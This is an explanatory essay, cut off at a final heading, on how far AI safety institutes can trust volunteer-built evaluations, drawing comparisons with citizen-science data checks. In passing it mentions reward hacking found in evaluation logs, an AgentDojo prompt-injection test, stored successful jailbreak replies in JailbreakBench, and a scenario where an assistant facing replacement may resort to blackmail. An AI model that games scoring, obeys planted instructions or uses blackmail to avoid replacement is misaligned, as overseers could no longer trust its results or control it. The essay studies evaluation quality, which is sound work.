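# Can public safety institutes rely on community-contributed evaluations of frontier AI?

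## What community-contributed evaluations are and why citizen science is a guide

A safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI models for risk. Its staff write their own tests, and they can also use community-contributed evaluations, which are tests in public libraries that people outside the institute designed, turned into runnable code or corrected. Suppose an institute has a new model to test, a small team and a library of more than a hundred such evaluations, nearly all by strangers. The team can run many of them with a single command each. But a worrying score on a test of dangerous knowledge might reflect real danger or a mistake in a volunteer's scoring code, and the team cannot tell which from the score alone.

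The first of these public bodies, by its own account, was Britain's AI Security Institute, a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. The American body was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the federal government has adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI (Terrill, 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*). The British institute has tested models for three years and said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not wish to mandate requirements for developers.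 It also cannot count on access to models. In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute might not get to test the two companies' next releases. An institute in this position depends heavily on the credibility of its findings.

Both institutes have used Inspect Evals, a free library of evaluations for Inspect AI, the testing framework that the UK institute released as open-source software in May 2024. According to Inspect Evals' *About the Register*, the library began that month as a handful of worked examples. The UK institute, the London organisation Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre, launched it publicly in November 2024. By then, more than a dozen outside users had contributed evaluations. Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* explains that the library was launched because organisations had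 each been building private versions of the same published tests, which duplicated the work and left it without peer review. The library has since grown to more than 120 evaluations, and its catalogue includes school arithmetic in ten languages, hacking contests, a quiz on Ugandan culture and a scenario in which a fictional company's AI assistant faces replacement and may resort to blackmail. Since May 2026, contributors have kept the code for new evaluations in their own repositories, and Inspect Evals lists it in a public register.

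### From a design to a reported number

An evaluation consists of a set of items, a procedure for running a model on them and a rule for scoring what the model does. The AI Security Institute's *Tutorial* explains that in Inspect AI these are separate pieces of code, called the dataset, the solver and the scorer. Each piece takes a lot of human judgement, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a nurse wants to know whether chatbots give safe advice when a child has swallowed something poisonous. To design an evaluation, she first has to decide what counts as safe, including whether a reply must mention a poison helpline and how early. Inspect Evals' *Benchmark Implementation Methodology* lists many such questions for anyone building an evaluation, including what score a trivial program would get by guessing or returning nothing. Under Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide*, maintainers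 generally do not accept an evaluation designed by an individual unless it has been published or adopted elsewhere, so the designs in the library come mostly from universities, AI companies and established evaluation groups.

The nurse then asks colleagues to write 200 items. In one, a two-year-old has bitten into a dishwasher tablet and the parent asks whether to make him vomit. Each item also needs a label, a short statement of the correct answer. Here the label is "No, and call the helpline." Writing and labelling are often separate jobs. For SecQA, a set of computer-security questions in the catalogue, GPT-4 generated the questions from a textbook and humans vetted them.

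A volunteer programmer now writes the implementation, the code that runs the evaluation in a given framework. She chooses the exact wording of the prompt, sets a maximum reply length and decides how to handle empty replies. An implementation can be wrong even when the design is sound. If the code cuts replies off at a hundred words, a model that starts with reassurance and mentions the helpline after that point gets no credit for the helpline.

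Most volunteers have contributed to Inspect Evals by porting, which means rewriting an already published evaluation for Inspect AI. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes five-week cohorts in which one project manager supervises five to ten volunteer engineers. The papers these volunteers work from often leave out settings that affect the score, and Abbas and colleagues also found bugs in the original researchers' code.

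The framework then sends all 200 questions to the model, logs the replies, and scores them. A scorer can be as simple as a search for a fixed phrase. If the wording varies too much for that, a second model can judge whether each reply agrees with its label. Inspect AI has a ready-made scorer that uses a model as the grader, but unless the user chooses another model, the one under test grades its own replies.

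If the scorer passes 164 of the 200 replies, the reported score is 82%, with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.82 \times 0.18 / 200}$, or about 2.7 percentage points. The standard error measures only how much the score would typically change if the nurse's colleagues had written a different 200 items of the same sort. It doesn't account for the truncated replies, the careless label or the lenient grader.

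Outsiders also contribute after an evaluation is in use, by reporting faults or sharing results. Under the policy in *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), the November release of the Inspect Evals library, maintainers accept code changes only from contributors they have already approved. Anyone else who finds a problem opens a public issue and uploads the logs that show it. Outsiders can contribute results to *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a public repository for scores from many frameworks and leaderboards. It keeps conflicting scores for the language model LLaMA as separate valid records, so that users can see the discrepancy and look for its cause.

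### Volunteers, experts and an official user

Citizen science is research in which volunteers who are not employed as scientists collect or classify data. It has a long record. *Assessing data quality in citizen science* (Kosmala, Wiggins and colleagues, 2016) dates the first observations of the US Cooperative Weather Service to 1890 and the first Christmas Bird Count, a National Audubon Society project, to 1900. By 2016, researchers had used the bird counts in more than 200 publications. In a later project, "Did You Feel It?", the US Geological Survey collects the public's reports of shaking and uses them to measure an earthquake's strength.

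People who run citizen science projects have much the same problem as a safety institute with a library of contributed evaluations. They have many contributors, know little about the skill of most of them, and have few experts to check the work. (In autumn 2025 Arcadia Impact, which then managed Inspect Evals, had asked for money for three full-time staff, but its contract with the British institute covered 1.2.) An official body also uses the results in its own name. The Geological Survey, for example, has to answer for a wrong earthquake map, whoever sent in the reports. Ecologists have worked on these difficulties for decades and have found that volunteers can often match professionals, which is reason enough to look at the ecologists' methods before inventing new ones for AI.

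### Readings and instruments

The comparison with citizen science does not hold for what contributors supply. A birdwatcher usually supplies a reading, such as four herons at a pond one morning, whereas the author of an evaluation supplies a measuring instrument that other people later use on one model after another.

A little notation makes the consequence exact. Let $\mu$ be the true value of some quantity, and let volunteer $i$ report

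$$x_i = \mu + b + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is that volunteer's own slip and $b$ is an error common to all the reports. If the slips are independent, centre on zero and have standard deviation $\sigma$, then the average of $n$ reports differs from $\mu + b$ by something like $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. A hundred volunteers cut the effect of individual slips to a tenth. They do nothing at all to $b$.

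Citizen science has examples of both random error and bias. Individual reports to the earthquake survey "Did You Feel It?" are unreliable measures of shaking, but the survey had gathered more than 750,000 of them by the time Kosmala and colleagues wrote, and they describe its results as highly accurate when compared with ground sensor readings. In Virginia's Save-Our-Streams programme, volunteers originally recorded only what was present in a stream, without counting, and analysts found that this protocol consistently overrated the condition of the water. More volunteers would have produced the same overestimate with a smaller margin of error, so the programme had to change the protocol, and moved to counts.

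Organisers of volunteer projects know this risk, and many of them control which instruments volunteers use. The rainfall network CoCoRaHS requires a standard gauge, and many water-quality projects lend out calibrated equipment. But volunteers who contribute AI evaluations build the measuring instrument themselves.

A flaw in an evaluation affects every model's score, but not necessarily equally. Suppose the scorer in the poisoning evaluation passes a reply only if it contains the words "do not induce vomiting". Model A nearly always uses that phrase when its advice is safe, but Model B sometimes writes "don't try to make him sick" instead. A gives safe advice on 80% of the items and B on 90%, but the scorer rejects one in twenty of A's safe replies and one in five of B's. The reported scores are therefore 76% for A and 72% for B, which puts the worse model ahead. With 200 items, and treating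 the two runs as independent, the four-point gap has a standard error of about 4.4 points, so a careful analyst would ignore it. If the nurse's colleagues write 2,000 items of the same kind instead, the standard error drops to about 1.4 points, and the institute becomes more confident in a false ranking.

Qin and Tong (2026), in *What Does an Evaluation License?*, found a real reversal of this sort in results from AgentDojo, an evaluation in Inspect Evals that tests whether outsiders can hijack an AI agent by planting instructions in the material it reads. They kept the recorded attack outcomes and changed only the rule for turning them into a success rate. Under the published rule, attacks succeeded 20.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 27.2% against GPT-4o-mini, so Gemini looked safer. A rule that makes the rate conditional on "utility", meaning success at the user's ordinary task, gave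 32.0% for Gemini and 19.7% for GPT-4o-mini. Claude 3.5 had the lowest rate under both rules. Qin and Tong class the second rule as disputed, and the difference is better described as a design choice than as a fault in the evaluation. The effect on an institute is similar to that of a fault, because someone outside it made a scoring decision that determined which of the two models looked safer, and repeating the runs would not have revealed that decision.

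Such decisions affect more people when code is shared. Abbas and colleagues warn that errors in a popular repository can spread through the whole research community. In a statement supporting Arcadia Impact's 2025 funding request, a member of the British institute's staff noted that CAISI had based its version of Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges, on the public one in Inspect Evals. If that implementation had a flaw, two governments could get the same wrong answer and take their agreement as confirmation. Staff of both institutes have complained about the quality of contributed implementations. Some of the errors they reported to Arcadia Impact crashed an evaluation, which made them easy to notice. Others gave no warning, such as badly configured tools, or models that earned points by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task.

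Some contributions to AI evaluation resemble readings, and the methods of citizen science should carry over to these fairly directly. If five nurses label the same item independently and one makes a mistake, the other four can outvote it. Scores that several laboratories submit for the same model help to separate a fluke from a stable result, though laboratories that all ran the same implementation also share its faults. The methods carry over less well to item-writing. One wrong label among 200 items shifts a score by at most half a percentage point, but wrong labels do not cancel out as birdwatchers' miscounts can, because nearly all of them take marks away from models that answered correctly. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a model that gives the right answer every time scores about 95%, and adding ten times as many items from the same writers would not change that. To find the errors,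 somebody has to read the items or compare the scores with those from a second evaluation that other people built separately to measure the same thing.

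## How volunteer data are checked and how accurate they turn out to be

Citizen science projects were checking volunteers' data long before anyone contributed an AI evaluation, and their organisers have tried most of the obvious methods. *Mechanisms for Data Quality and Validation in Citizen Science* (Wiggins, Newman and colleagues, 2011) lists 18 mechanisms, drawn from a survey of organisers and from more than 50 projects the researchers knew first-hand. It groups them by when they act and by the source of the error. Some errors come from participants, as when a beginner mistakes one hawk for another, and others come from the protocol, meaning the instructions and equipment that everyone uses.

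| Source of error | When the mechanism acts | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | Before participation | Quality assurance plan |
| Protocol | During | Repeated samples or tasks; control items; uniform or calibrated equipment |
| Protocol | After | Data mining |
| Participants | Before and during | Training; testing |
| Participants | During and after | Rating of performance; filtering of unusual reports |
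| Participants | After | Contacting people about unusual reports; automatic recognition of images or text; expert review |
| Participants | Throughout | Personal knowledge of participants' skills |
| Both | During | Paper data sheets alongside online entry; vouchers |
| Both | After | Triangulation; statistical normalisation; documentation of the checks used |

Control items are cases whose answers the organisers already know. A voucher is a photograph, recording or specimen that lets somebody else check an identification later. Triangulation means comparing the volunteers' data with another source, such as satellite images. Wiggins and colleagues classify repetition as a protection against faults in the protocol, but it protects against them only if an expert repeats the measurement by a better method.

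The survey gives a rough idea of which checks projects used. Wiggins and colleagues wrote to about 840 contacts and received 63 complete replies (about 8%). Some contacts shared a project, so the response rate for projects was higher, but at most about 22%. Most replies came from small and medium-sized projects in the United States, and the median project had one full-time post. Among the 60 that described their checks, 77% used expert review, 40% photographs, 23% replication by several participants and 18% automatic filtering. Every project that used automatic filtering also used expert review, and only two projects used control items.

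Most of these checks look for mistakes by contributors. Wiggins and colleagues noticed that the field generally has the same priority and pays far less attention to faults in the protocol. A safety institute would need the opposite priorities, because a contributed evaluation is itself a protocol.

Expert review is also hard to sustain as a project grows. In the survey, projects with larger budgets used it somewhat less. Wiggins and colleagues thought this suggested that projects can grow too large for expert review, though the correlation was weak and they had to assume that projects with larger budgets also had more contributors. Ten years later, experts still did most of the checking. In *The Verification of Ecological Citizen Science Data*, Baker, Drury and colleagues (2021) looked at 259 schemes that had featured in published research and could find no account of how records were verified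 for 117 of them. Of the other 142, 118 used experts, 24 relied on agreement among the community, and 14 used automated checks alongside another method. Baker and colleagues recommend having software or the community check most records and sending experts only the doubtful ones.

### eBird's filter and its blind spot

eBird, which the Cornell Lab of Ornithology runs, collects birdwatchers' lists from all over the world and already works in roughly this way. Kelling, Fink and colleagues (2015), in *Taking a ‘Big Data’ approach to data quality*, describe how a record gets in. Most of them worked at the Lab.

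Before eBird accepts a list of sightings, a birdwatcher has to enter where and when she watched, for how long, how far she walked, how many people were with her, how many birds of each species she saw, and whether she is reporting every species she noticed. Software then compares each entry with a filter for the region and season, based on earlier eBird records and expert opinion. If she lists a scarlet tanager in Vermont in January, when the species should be in South America, the software flags the entry and immediately asks her to check it, so she can correct a typing mistake.

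If she stands by her tanager report, it goes to a regional expert, who may write to her for details. If she does not reply within 14 days, the record becomes unconfirmed unless the expert tries again, according to the Vermont Center for Ecostudies' *How eBird Vermont Checks Your Observations*. An unconfirmed record stays on her personal list but does not appear in the public data.

When Kelling and colleagues described the system, eBird held 260 million observations. The filter flagged about 5% of the records submitted each year, and about half of those were eventually marked invalid. In 2014, a little over 950 reviewers had more than 3.5 million flagged records to check, or about 3,700 each. In January, Birding Wire (2026) put the total at 2 billion observations, nearly eight times as many. If the filter has kept flagging 5% of records, reviewers have had about 87 million more to check since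 2015. Software now does a little more of the checking. Since April 2025, Merlin, Cornell's bird identification app, has been catching misidentified birds in uploaded photographs, according to a critical blog post, *eBird data will never be reliable for some species* (2025).

These checks cover only records that look unlikely. If the birdwatcher had mistaken a downy woodpecker for a hairy woodpecker, a very similar bird that also lives in Vermont all year, the filter would not have flagged the record and the error would have entered the database. Look-alike species are also the main criticism in the blog post, since people may consistently mistake the rarer of two species for the more common one, or the reverse.

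Streby and colleagues tested eBird's checks in *Assessing veracity of web-based citizen science projects*. In 2017 they opened accounts for 196 invented birdwatchers and submitted made-up sightings. eBird accepted all 19,295 sightings of species it expected at the given place and date. Of 93 sightings just outside the expected range or season, it accepted 27 and either rejected the other 66 or left them undecided for more than two and a half years.

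The audit is a preprint by Streby and colleagues, who are in open dispute with Cornell, and parts of it are weak. They conclude that eBird accepts at most 29% of true but slightly unusual records. But all 93 of their unusual sightings were false and backed with stock phrases from a prepared list, so reviewers were right to reject them. Someone who had really seen the bird might have offered a photograph or a better description. Streby and colleagues also write that rejected records usually vanish from the observer's own account, which contradicts the Vermont Center for Ecostudies. Their stronger evidence is that eBird accepted every plausible invention. This doesn't measure how often honest birdwatchers make plausible mistakes, but it confirms that the filter cannot catch them.

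A filter of this kind can also block correct records. If a species spreads north, the first people to see it there have to persuade a reviewer, and some will fail or not answer the reviewer's email. Once a reviewer changes the filter, new records enter without review, and an analyst may date the bird's arrival to the year of the change. Streby and colleagues think this makes eBird useless for studying shifts in range, which is a stronger claim than their data support. UC Davis' *Can Citizen Science be Trusted?* reports that eBird and the nature-recording platform iNaturalist both capture the known seasonal patterns of birds in northern California and Nevada. The iNaturalist result is stronger evidence, because its records are mostly photographs that other users check, whereas eBird's filter is built on known patterns and tends to reproduce them.

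Safety institutes should be wary of relying on the same kind of check. Maintainers who inspect a contributed evaluation only when its scores look odd will miss every fault that produces a believable score. They will also be most suspicious of the results an institute most needs to know about, because institutes test new models partly to find abilities that earlier models did not have.

### Comparisons with professionals

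Kosmala and colleagues give 70 to 95% as the typical accuracy of volunteers who identify species. They also show that professionals are an imperfect standard for comparison. Experts who examined the same street trees in Massachusetts agreed on the species 98% of the time but on the tree's condition only 89%. Professionals' estimates of how much of a patch of seashore each organism covered were only 77 to 87% similar. Under ideal conditions, single experienced observers flying over Alaska recorded 68% of the moose known to be there. A volunteer who agrees with a professional 85% of the time on a task like the seashore one may be doing as well as a second professional would.

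The results from Bumble Bee Watch, a North American project, look much worse. Its users upload a photograph of a bumble bee and pick a name with the help of a pictorial key, and an expert then confirms or corrects the name. MacPhail, Gibson and colleagues (2020), in *Using Bumble Bee Watch to investigate the accuracy and perception*, analysed more than 22,000 of these records. For each species, let $U$ be the number of records that users submitted under its name, $E$ the number that experts assigned to it, and $C$ the number on which both agreed. MacPhail and colleagues calculated

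$$\text{percent agreement} = \frac{C}{U}, \qquad \text{veracity} = \frac{C}{E},$$

each multiplied by 100. Averaged over all species, percent agreement was 53.2% and veracity 55.9%.

This average gives a species with a handful of records the same weight as one with thousands, so it doesn't mean that users got about half of the photographs wrong. If one species had 900 records and 90% agreement and another had 100 records and 16% agreement, the average per species would be 53%, although users had named 83% of the bees correctly. The more endangered a species was, the lower its percent agreement tended to be and the higher its veracity. One would expect this pattern if people hope to find rare bees, because they would recognise most of the real ones but also report many false ones. A conservation agency that relied on the users' names without checking them would overestimate how common endangered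 bees are. The project's experts correct the names, so its finished database does not have this problem.

Hope may also explain a discrepancy between volunteers' and professionals' rabbit counts in Australia. In March 2017 a rabbit-control programme released K5, a new strain of a rabbit-killing virus, and asked volunteer land managers to count their rabbits by spotlight before and after. *The impact of RHDV-K5 on rabbit populations in Australia* (Cox, Ramsey and colleagues, 2019) compared 219 of the volunteers' sites with 22 where professionals did the counting. Rabbit numbers fell by an average of 34% a month at the volunteers' sites, with uncertainty ranging from a 74% fall to a 3% rise. At the professionals' sites they hardly changed on average, whether or not anyone had released K5 there. When Cox and colleagues modelled the two sets together, they estimated that monthly growth was 32%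 lower at the volunteers' sites.

The land managers knew that they had released the virus, and most presumably wanted it to work. Cox and colleagues could have tested whether this hope biased the counts by sending some of them a harmless placebo, but the organisers feared that landholders would stop trusting them if they found out. Without a placebo, other explanations can't be ruled out. Only 219 of the 738 selected sites returned complete data. Another rabbit virus had already swept through the country, and volunteers with no rabbits left had dropped out, so the remaining sites may have been ones that it had largely spared. The 22 professional sites may also have been too few to reveal a real decline. On average, the volunteers were about as likely as the professionals to detect a rabbit that was there. The 32% is therefore a difference between two sets of sites, and nobody knows how much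 of it is due to miscounting.

Contributors of AI evaluations usually know what result to expect. A volunteer who ports a published test, for example, usually knows the reported score and may stop looking for bugs once her own score comes close to it.

Individual cases like these can support either side, so Aceves-Bueno, Adeleye and colleagues (2017), in *The Accuracy of Citizen Science Data*, gathered 63 studies from before 2014 that had compared volunteers' data with a reference, usually professionals' data. They extracted 1,363 comparisons and set thresholds that they call relatively low. Of the comparisons that had been tested for a difference, 62% showed no significant one. Of those with a correlation, 51% reached 0.5, and of those with a percent agreement, 55% reached 80%.

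The 62% is the least reassuring of these figures, since a test may find no significant difference just because it has too little data. Many of the studies were small, and when Aceves-Bueno and colleagues pooled the tests, volunteers and professionals did differ significantly overall. The studies' abstracts were more positive than their data, with 73% describing the volunteers' contribution positively and only 13% negatively. Aceves-Bueno and colleagues suggest that researchers had often picked out the usable data from the rest, and that words like "reliable" have no agreed meaning.

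A newer scoping review, *The academic impact of Open Science*, counts 46 studies in which volunteers' data were at least as good as professionals', 24 with neutral or mixed results, and 8 in which volunteers' data were worse. It classifies each study by its overall outcome, so its counts probably have some of the same optimistic bias.

Texas has one of the longer records for comparing volunteer and professional data. *Accuracy of long-term volunteer water monitoring data* (Albus, Thompson and colleagues, 2020) compared trained volunteers' readings from streams there with professionals' readings from 1992 to 2016, and found no significant difference in about 80% of 82 comparisons. However, there were on average about six professional samples and nine volunteer samples per station per year, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

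In the city of Denton, Albus and colleagues could match readings taken at the same place within five days of each other. The volunteers' figures for dissolved oxygen were too low at every station and in every year. After Albus and colleagues added 2 milligrams per litre to all of them, 91% of the oxygen comparisons showed no significant difference. This result slightly overstates the volunteers' accuracy, since the correction came from the same data as the test. Still, it shows that a project can sometimes correct an error common to all its volunteers with a single number, provided that somebody else has measured the same water. An institute with only one implementation of an evaluation cannot make such a correction because it has no other results to compare.

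### What separates good projects from poor ones

Volunteers' accuracy depends heavily on the task. In one study that Kosmala and colleagues cite, volunteers correctly identified 82% of easy plant species and 65% of hard ones, while professionals correctly identified 88% overall. Volunteers in Massachusetts named a street tree's genus correctly 94% of the time and its species 79%. American seventh graders, aged about 12, correctly identified a crab's species 95% of the time and its sex 80%. Accuracy can also vary between tasks within a single protocol. In *Data Reliability in a Citizen Science Protocol for Monitoring Stingless Bees*, volunteers and experts watched 30-second videos of a nest entrance and got similar counts of bees entering and leaving. But volunteers who watched other people's videos counted more bees carrying pollen than the experts did.

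Organisers can't always tell in advance which tasks will be hard. MacPhail and colleagues asked users and experts how easy each bumble bee was to identify. The users' ratings matched their percent agreement fairly well, but the experts' ratings were too optimistic. This is a good reason to test a task on volunteers before relying on it, as Kosmala and colleagues advise. In the Mountain Watch project, hikers made fewer mistakes recording alpine plants after the organisers sent them to plots where the species were known to grow, instead of letting them choose spots along the trail.

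Training can improve volunteers' data, sometimes quickly. Figuerola-Ferrando, Linares and colleagues (2023), in *Marine Citizen Science and the Conservation of Mediterranean Corals*, taught recreational divers to inspect about 100 colonies of red gorgonian, a soft coral, and record how many were damaged. After a talk of one or two hours, 36% of the divers reached 100 colonies on their first dive. When divers came back for a second session one to three months later, 93% did, and their damage estimates varied much less from diver to diver. The average estimate was close to the scientists' both times. No comparison group repeated the dive without the second lesson, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

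Volunteers who took longer courses have matched paid staff. The Monarch Larva Monitoring Project trained volunteers in workshops lasting 4 to 11 hours, and Kosmala and colleagues report that the volunteers' data were at least as good as those of hired field assistants.

Across the studies that Aceves-Bueno and colleagues collected, training and longer participation were each associated with around 20% higher agreement with the reference data. Agreement was 68% higher among volunteers with an economic or health stake in the outcome than among ordinary volunteers. But a stake can bias people as well as make them careful, and the land managers in the rabbit counts also had a stake, which may have influenced what they saw. Together, all the features in the analysis explained only about a fifth of the variation in accuracy, so an outsider cannot confidently predict a project's quality from a short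 list of its characteristics.

Good projects also record how each volunteer worked. eBird requires volunteers to report how long each walk took, because a list with no woodpeckers is stronger evidence that they are absent after three hours than after five minutes. Analysts can adjust for this difference only if they know the times. For an AI evaluation, the equivalent details include the exact prompt, the model version and the maximum reply length.

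Kosmala and colleagues turn these lessons into nine questions for judging a project. For example, they ask whether the organisers piloted the procedure, standardised the equipment, and compared volunteers with professionals while also checking how far the professionals agreed with each other. Brown and Williams (2018), in *The potential for citizen science to produce reliable and useful information*, likewise say that quality depends on a project's objectives, design and analysis, and on the volunteers' training and performance.

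Neither list includes the use of volunteers as a defect in itself, and the evidence mostly supports this. If volunteer status predicted quality, volunteers would do worse than professionals given the same task, the same instructions and similar training. They did no worse in the monarch project or, on average, among the coral divers, but they probably did worse with the harder plants. Aceves-Bueno and colleagues' results are less useful here than they seem, because any disagreement with a professional counts against the volunteer, even when the professional is wrong.

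Volunteers seem to differ more from one another than professionals do. Kosmala and colleagues call this potentially high variability the only known bias specific to citizen science. First-time coral divers gave a much wider range of answers than the scientists, and in the rabbit surveys the chance of detecting an animal varied far more from site to site when volunteers were counting. This variability is tolerable in a bird survey, which averages observations from thousands of people. A contributed evaluation often has one main programmer, whose choices are not averaged with anyone else's, so the institute that runs it depends on that person's skill.

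## How a contributed AI evaluation is vetted

Before an institute relies on a contributed evaluation, someone should check whether the code runs as intended, whether the items and their answers are right, and whether the score measures the stated risk. A reviewer who can do one of these checks may not be able to do the other two. In the nurse's poisoning evaluation, a programmer can confirm that the code sends all 200 questions and scores every reply without knowing any toxicology, and a toxicologist can check the answers without being able to read the code. Even if both find no errors, the score may still be a poor guide to children's safety, for instance because the nurse's colleagues wrote the questions as tidy paragraphs, while frightened parents type a few misspelt words.

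### What reviewers at Inspect Evals checked

Abbas and colleagues describe the process as it stood in 2025. A volunteer in a five-week cohort first wrote a development plan covering the evaluation's scope, method, scoring and verification. Her project manager and another volunteer reviewed the plan before she started coding. Volunteers then worked in pairs and ran each other's implementations on part of the data, and the manager and a peer reviewed the draft. Contributors outside the cohorts followed a written guide, and maintainers reviewed their code.

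Every contribution also had to pass automated tests. The simplest kind, a unit test, gives one piece of code a known input and checks the output. For the poisoning scorer, a unit test might supply the reply "Do not induce vomiting, and ring the poison helpline now" and check that the scorer accepts it. On this point, Inspect Evals follows UK AISI's *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, which requires unit tests for every custom tool and scorer. A unit test covers only the cases its writer thought of. If she didn't anticipate "don't try to make him sick", the scorer can reject that reply in every run and still pass all its tests.

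Reviewers were more likely to notice a fault in an evaluation when they read the run logs, which record everything a model did on each item. They checked that a model or a person could complete the items, since a broken tool can make a capable model look incompetent. They also looked for reward hacking, in which a model earns the points without doing the task.

Contributors then ran leading models on the evaluation and compared the scores with published ones. Abbas and colleagues required a match within "+/-5% deviation" and an investigation of any larger gap. Investigations were fairly common because the original papers left out settings such as the temperature, which controls how random a model's replies are. Contributors were supposed to run the whole dataset when they could afford it, but often they ran a random subset, up to $100 or 10 to 20% of the data.

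By spring 2026, contributors had to supply more documentation. Inspect Evals' *Evaluation Checklist* required a summary of the evaluation's overall quality, an analysis of the logs from each model tested, and a validity report on whether the evaluation's name was accurate and its dataset and scoring were sound. A human maintainer then reviewed the code. The checklist recommended that contributors have AI agents produce the three documents, and warned that writing them without agents was a lot of work.

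### How much a matching score proves

The comparison with published scores looks like the most objective of these checks, but on a small subset it proves little. Suppose a model's true score on an evaluation is 60%, and a volunteer has ported the evaluation perfectly. If she runs $n$ randomly chosen items, 95% of the scores she might get lie within

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{n}}$$

of the true one. For 100 items this is about 9.6 percentage points, so a perfect port could easily score 52% or 68%. To get the margin down to 5 points she needs about 369 items, because $1.96^2 \times 0.24 / 0.05^2 \approx 369$. If she can only run 10 to 20% of the data, the whole evaluation would have to contain somewhere between 1,800 and 3,700 items. Cybench has 40.

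A reviewer who accepts any score from 55 to 65% on 100 items would reject a perfect port about 26% of the time. She would accept a faulty port about half the time if the bug lowered the model's score by 5 points, and about 18% of the time if it lowered the score by 10. Sampling error is slightly smaller when the published score covers the same finite set from which she draws her items. With 100 items out of 500, the margin of error is 8.6 points instead of 9.6.

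These calculations treat the 5% as percentage points, but Abbas and colleagues do not state whether they mean points or a relative difference. A relative 5% would require more items. For a published score of 60%, it is 3 points, which takes about 1,025 items. For a hard test with a published score of 10%, it is half a point, and the volunteer would need nearly 14,000 items.

Later instructions allowed even smaller samples. Under *AGENTS.md*, Inspect Evals' guide for AI agents working on the library, agents plan a comparison with up to three models, using the full dataset or $5 of computing per model, whichever is cheaper. If $5 covers fewer than 20 items, the agent must warn the contributor that the sample is too small. With 20 items, the margin of error at a true score of 60% is 21 points. A run of that size can reveal a crash or a scorer that rejects everything, but it can't confirm that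 a port reproduces the original.

Running each item several times helps only up to a point. If a volunteer runs $n$ items $K$ times each, the variance of her average score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{items}} + \frac{V_{\text{runs}}}{K}\right),$$

where $V_{\text{items}}$ reflects how much the items differ in difficulty and $V_{\text{runs}}$ how much the score on a single item typically changes from one run to the next. Abbas and colleagues estimate both from a pilot of 100 items run ten times each. They stop adding repetitions when $V_{\text{runs}}/K$ is small beside $V_{\text{items}}$, which no amount of repetition reduces.

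A reviewer can learn much more from 100 items by comparing the two implementations item by item. Abbas and colleagues use this paired method to compare models, and it should work for scorers too. Suppose she runs the original scorer and the volunteer's version on the same 100 recorded replies. The original passes 60 and the new one passes 56, and they disagree only on four replies that the new scorer rejected. If the results had come from separate runs, the margin of error on the 4-point gap would be nearly 14 points, and she would put the gap down to chance. Because the replies are the same, the margin is 3.9 points. She can also read the four replies, and may see within minutes that all four contain the phrase "don't make him sick". This check would not find a badly worded prompt, since the replies already exist, and it works only if the original code runs.

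### Code that does not run

The code for a published evaluation often doesn't run. In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked for every paper from December 2022 to October 2024 that introduced a safety evaluation on one of three topics: jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), prompt injection (hostile instructions planted in material that a model reads) and hallucination (falsehoods stated confidently). They found 31 papers, of which 27 had a public code repository. Two doctoral researchers, one junior and one senior, independently tried to run each repository on a powerful server. They followed the instructions, fixed what they could and gave up after four hours. The work took more than 220 hours, and Chu and colleagues kept the better of the two results for each repository.

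Even so, only 39% of the evaluations ran without changes, and another 29% ran after repairs. Only 16% came with a flawless installation guide, and only 6% had any ethical guidance in the repository. These percentages count all 31 papers, including the four with no public code, so the rates among the 27 papers with public code are slightly higher. For example, the 12 evaluations that ran without changes make up 44% of those 27. The most common faults were mundane, such as the wrong version of a software library or a file path that existed only on the original researcher's computer. Later evaluations were no more likely to run than earlier ones.

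Version 1.0 of OpenAI's Python library broke older programs, and six of the 27 repositories did not account for the change. Both testers got the evaluations to run, but one rewrote the outdated commands according to OpenAI's guide, while the other added code that translated between the old and new versions or altered the library itself. Chu and colleagues warn that such undocumented repairs could lead two laboratories to report different scores for what they both call the same test. They did not measure how far the scores diverged or check whether any of the code calculated its score correctly. Some of the 12 evaluations that ran immediately may therefore produce wrong scores, and some of the others may have no faults beyond their installation guides.

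The lack of ethical guidance matters because some repositories contain harmful material. The companion repository of JailbreakBench, a widely cited test, stores 940 replies in plain text, with no warning, that its makers marked as successful jailbreaks, including phishing instructions. A reviewer who checks only whether a test is sound would miss this, but an institute that recommends the test would probably be held responsible for it.

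Papers with runnable code received more citations than papers with no available code. Citations also rose with the authors' prominence, but not with the code's scores for style or maintainability. Users do not seem to reward careful code, so an institute can't assume that a much-cited evaluation has had much scrutiny.

### What a listing in the register requires

In May 2026, Inspect Evals opened a register that deals mainly with this sort of problem, after thorough checks on every submission had become unsustainable. Inspect Evals requires the contributor's own repository to depend on Inspect AI, mark each task with the label the framework looks for, include a standard file that lets other people install it, and fix the version of any outside material it uses. The last two requirements should prevent many of the failures Chu and colleagues ran into.

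Software then checks that the entry is complete, that the repository is public, that the entry points to one exact version of the code, and that the name isn't already taken. Next, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, reviews the entry. According to Inspect Evals, Claude checks that the tasks exist at the locations listed in the entry, that each has a dataset and a scorer, that the description fits the code, and that the code doesn't steal passwords or mine cryptocurrency. Claude can block an entry, but a human maintainer can overrule it. These checks don't establish that the scorer is correct.

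Inspect Evals now treats its old standards for validity and scoring as advice that contributors don't have to follow. Most quality check results inform users but don't keep an evaluation out. Inspect Evals planned to show how well each evaluation meets the standards and let users decide how much that matters to them. It is also considering a minimum standard for accepting evaluations. In the meantime, whoever submits or updates an evaluation vouches for that version of the code.

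This policy is reasonable for a catalogue, since a strict one would leave out many useful tests. But an institute's staff could easily misread it, because the library's older evaluations and the register's newer ones appear in the same documentation. Some of the older ones went through plan reviews, log reading and a comparison with published scores, while an evaluation listed in June may have had none of these checks. Anyone who wants to rely on a test therefore has to find out when it was added as well as whether it is listed.

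### Wrong answers in an expert exam

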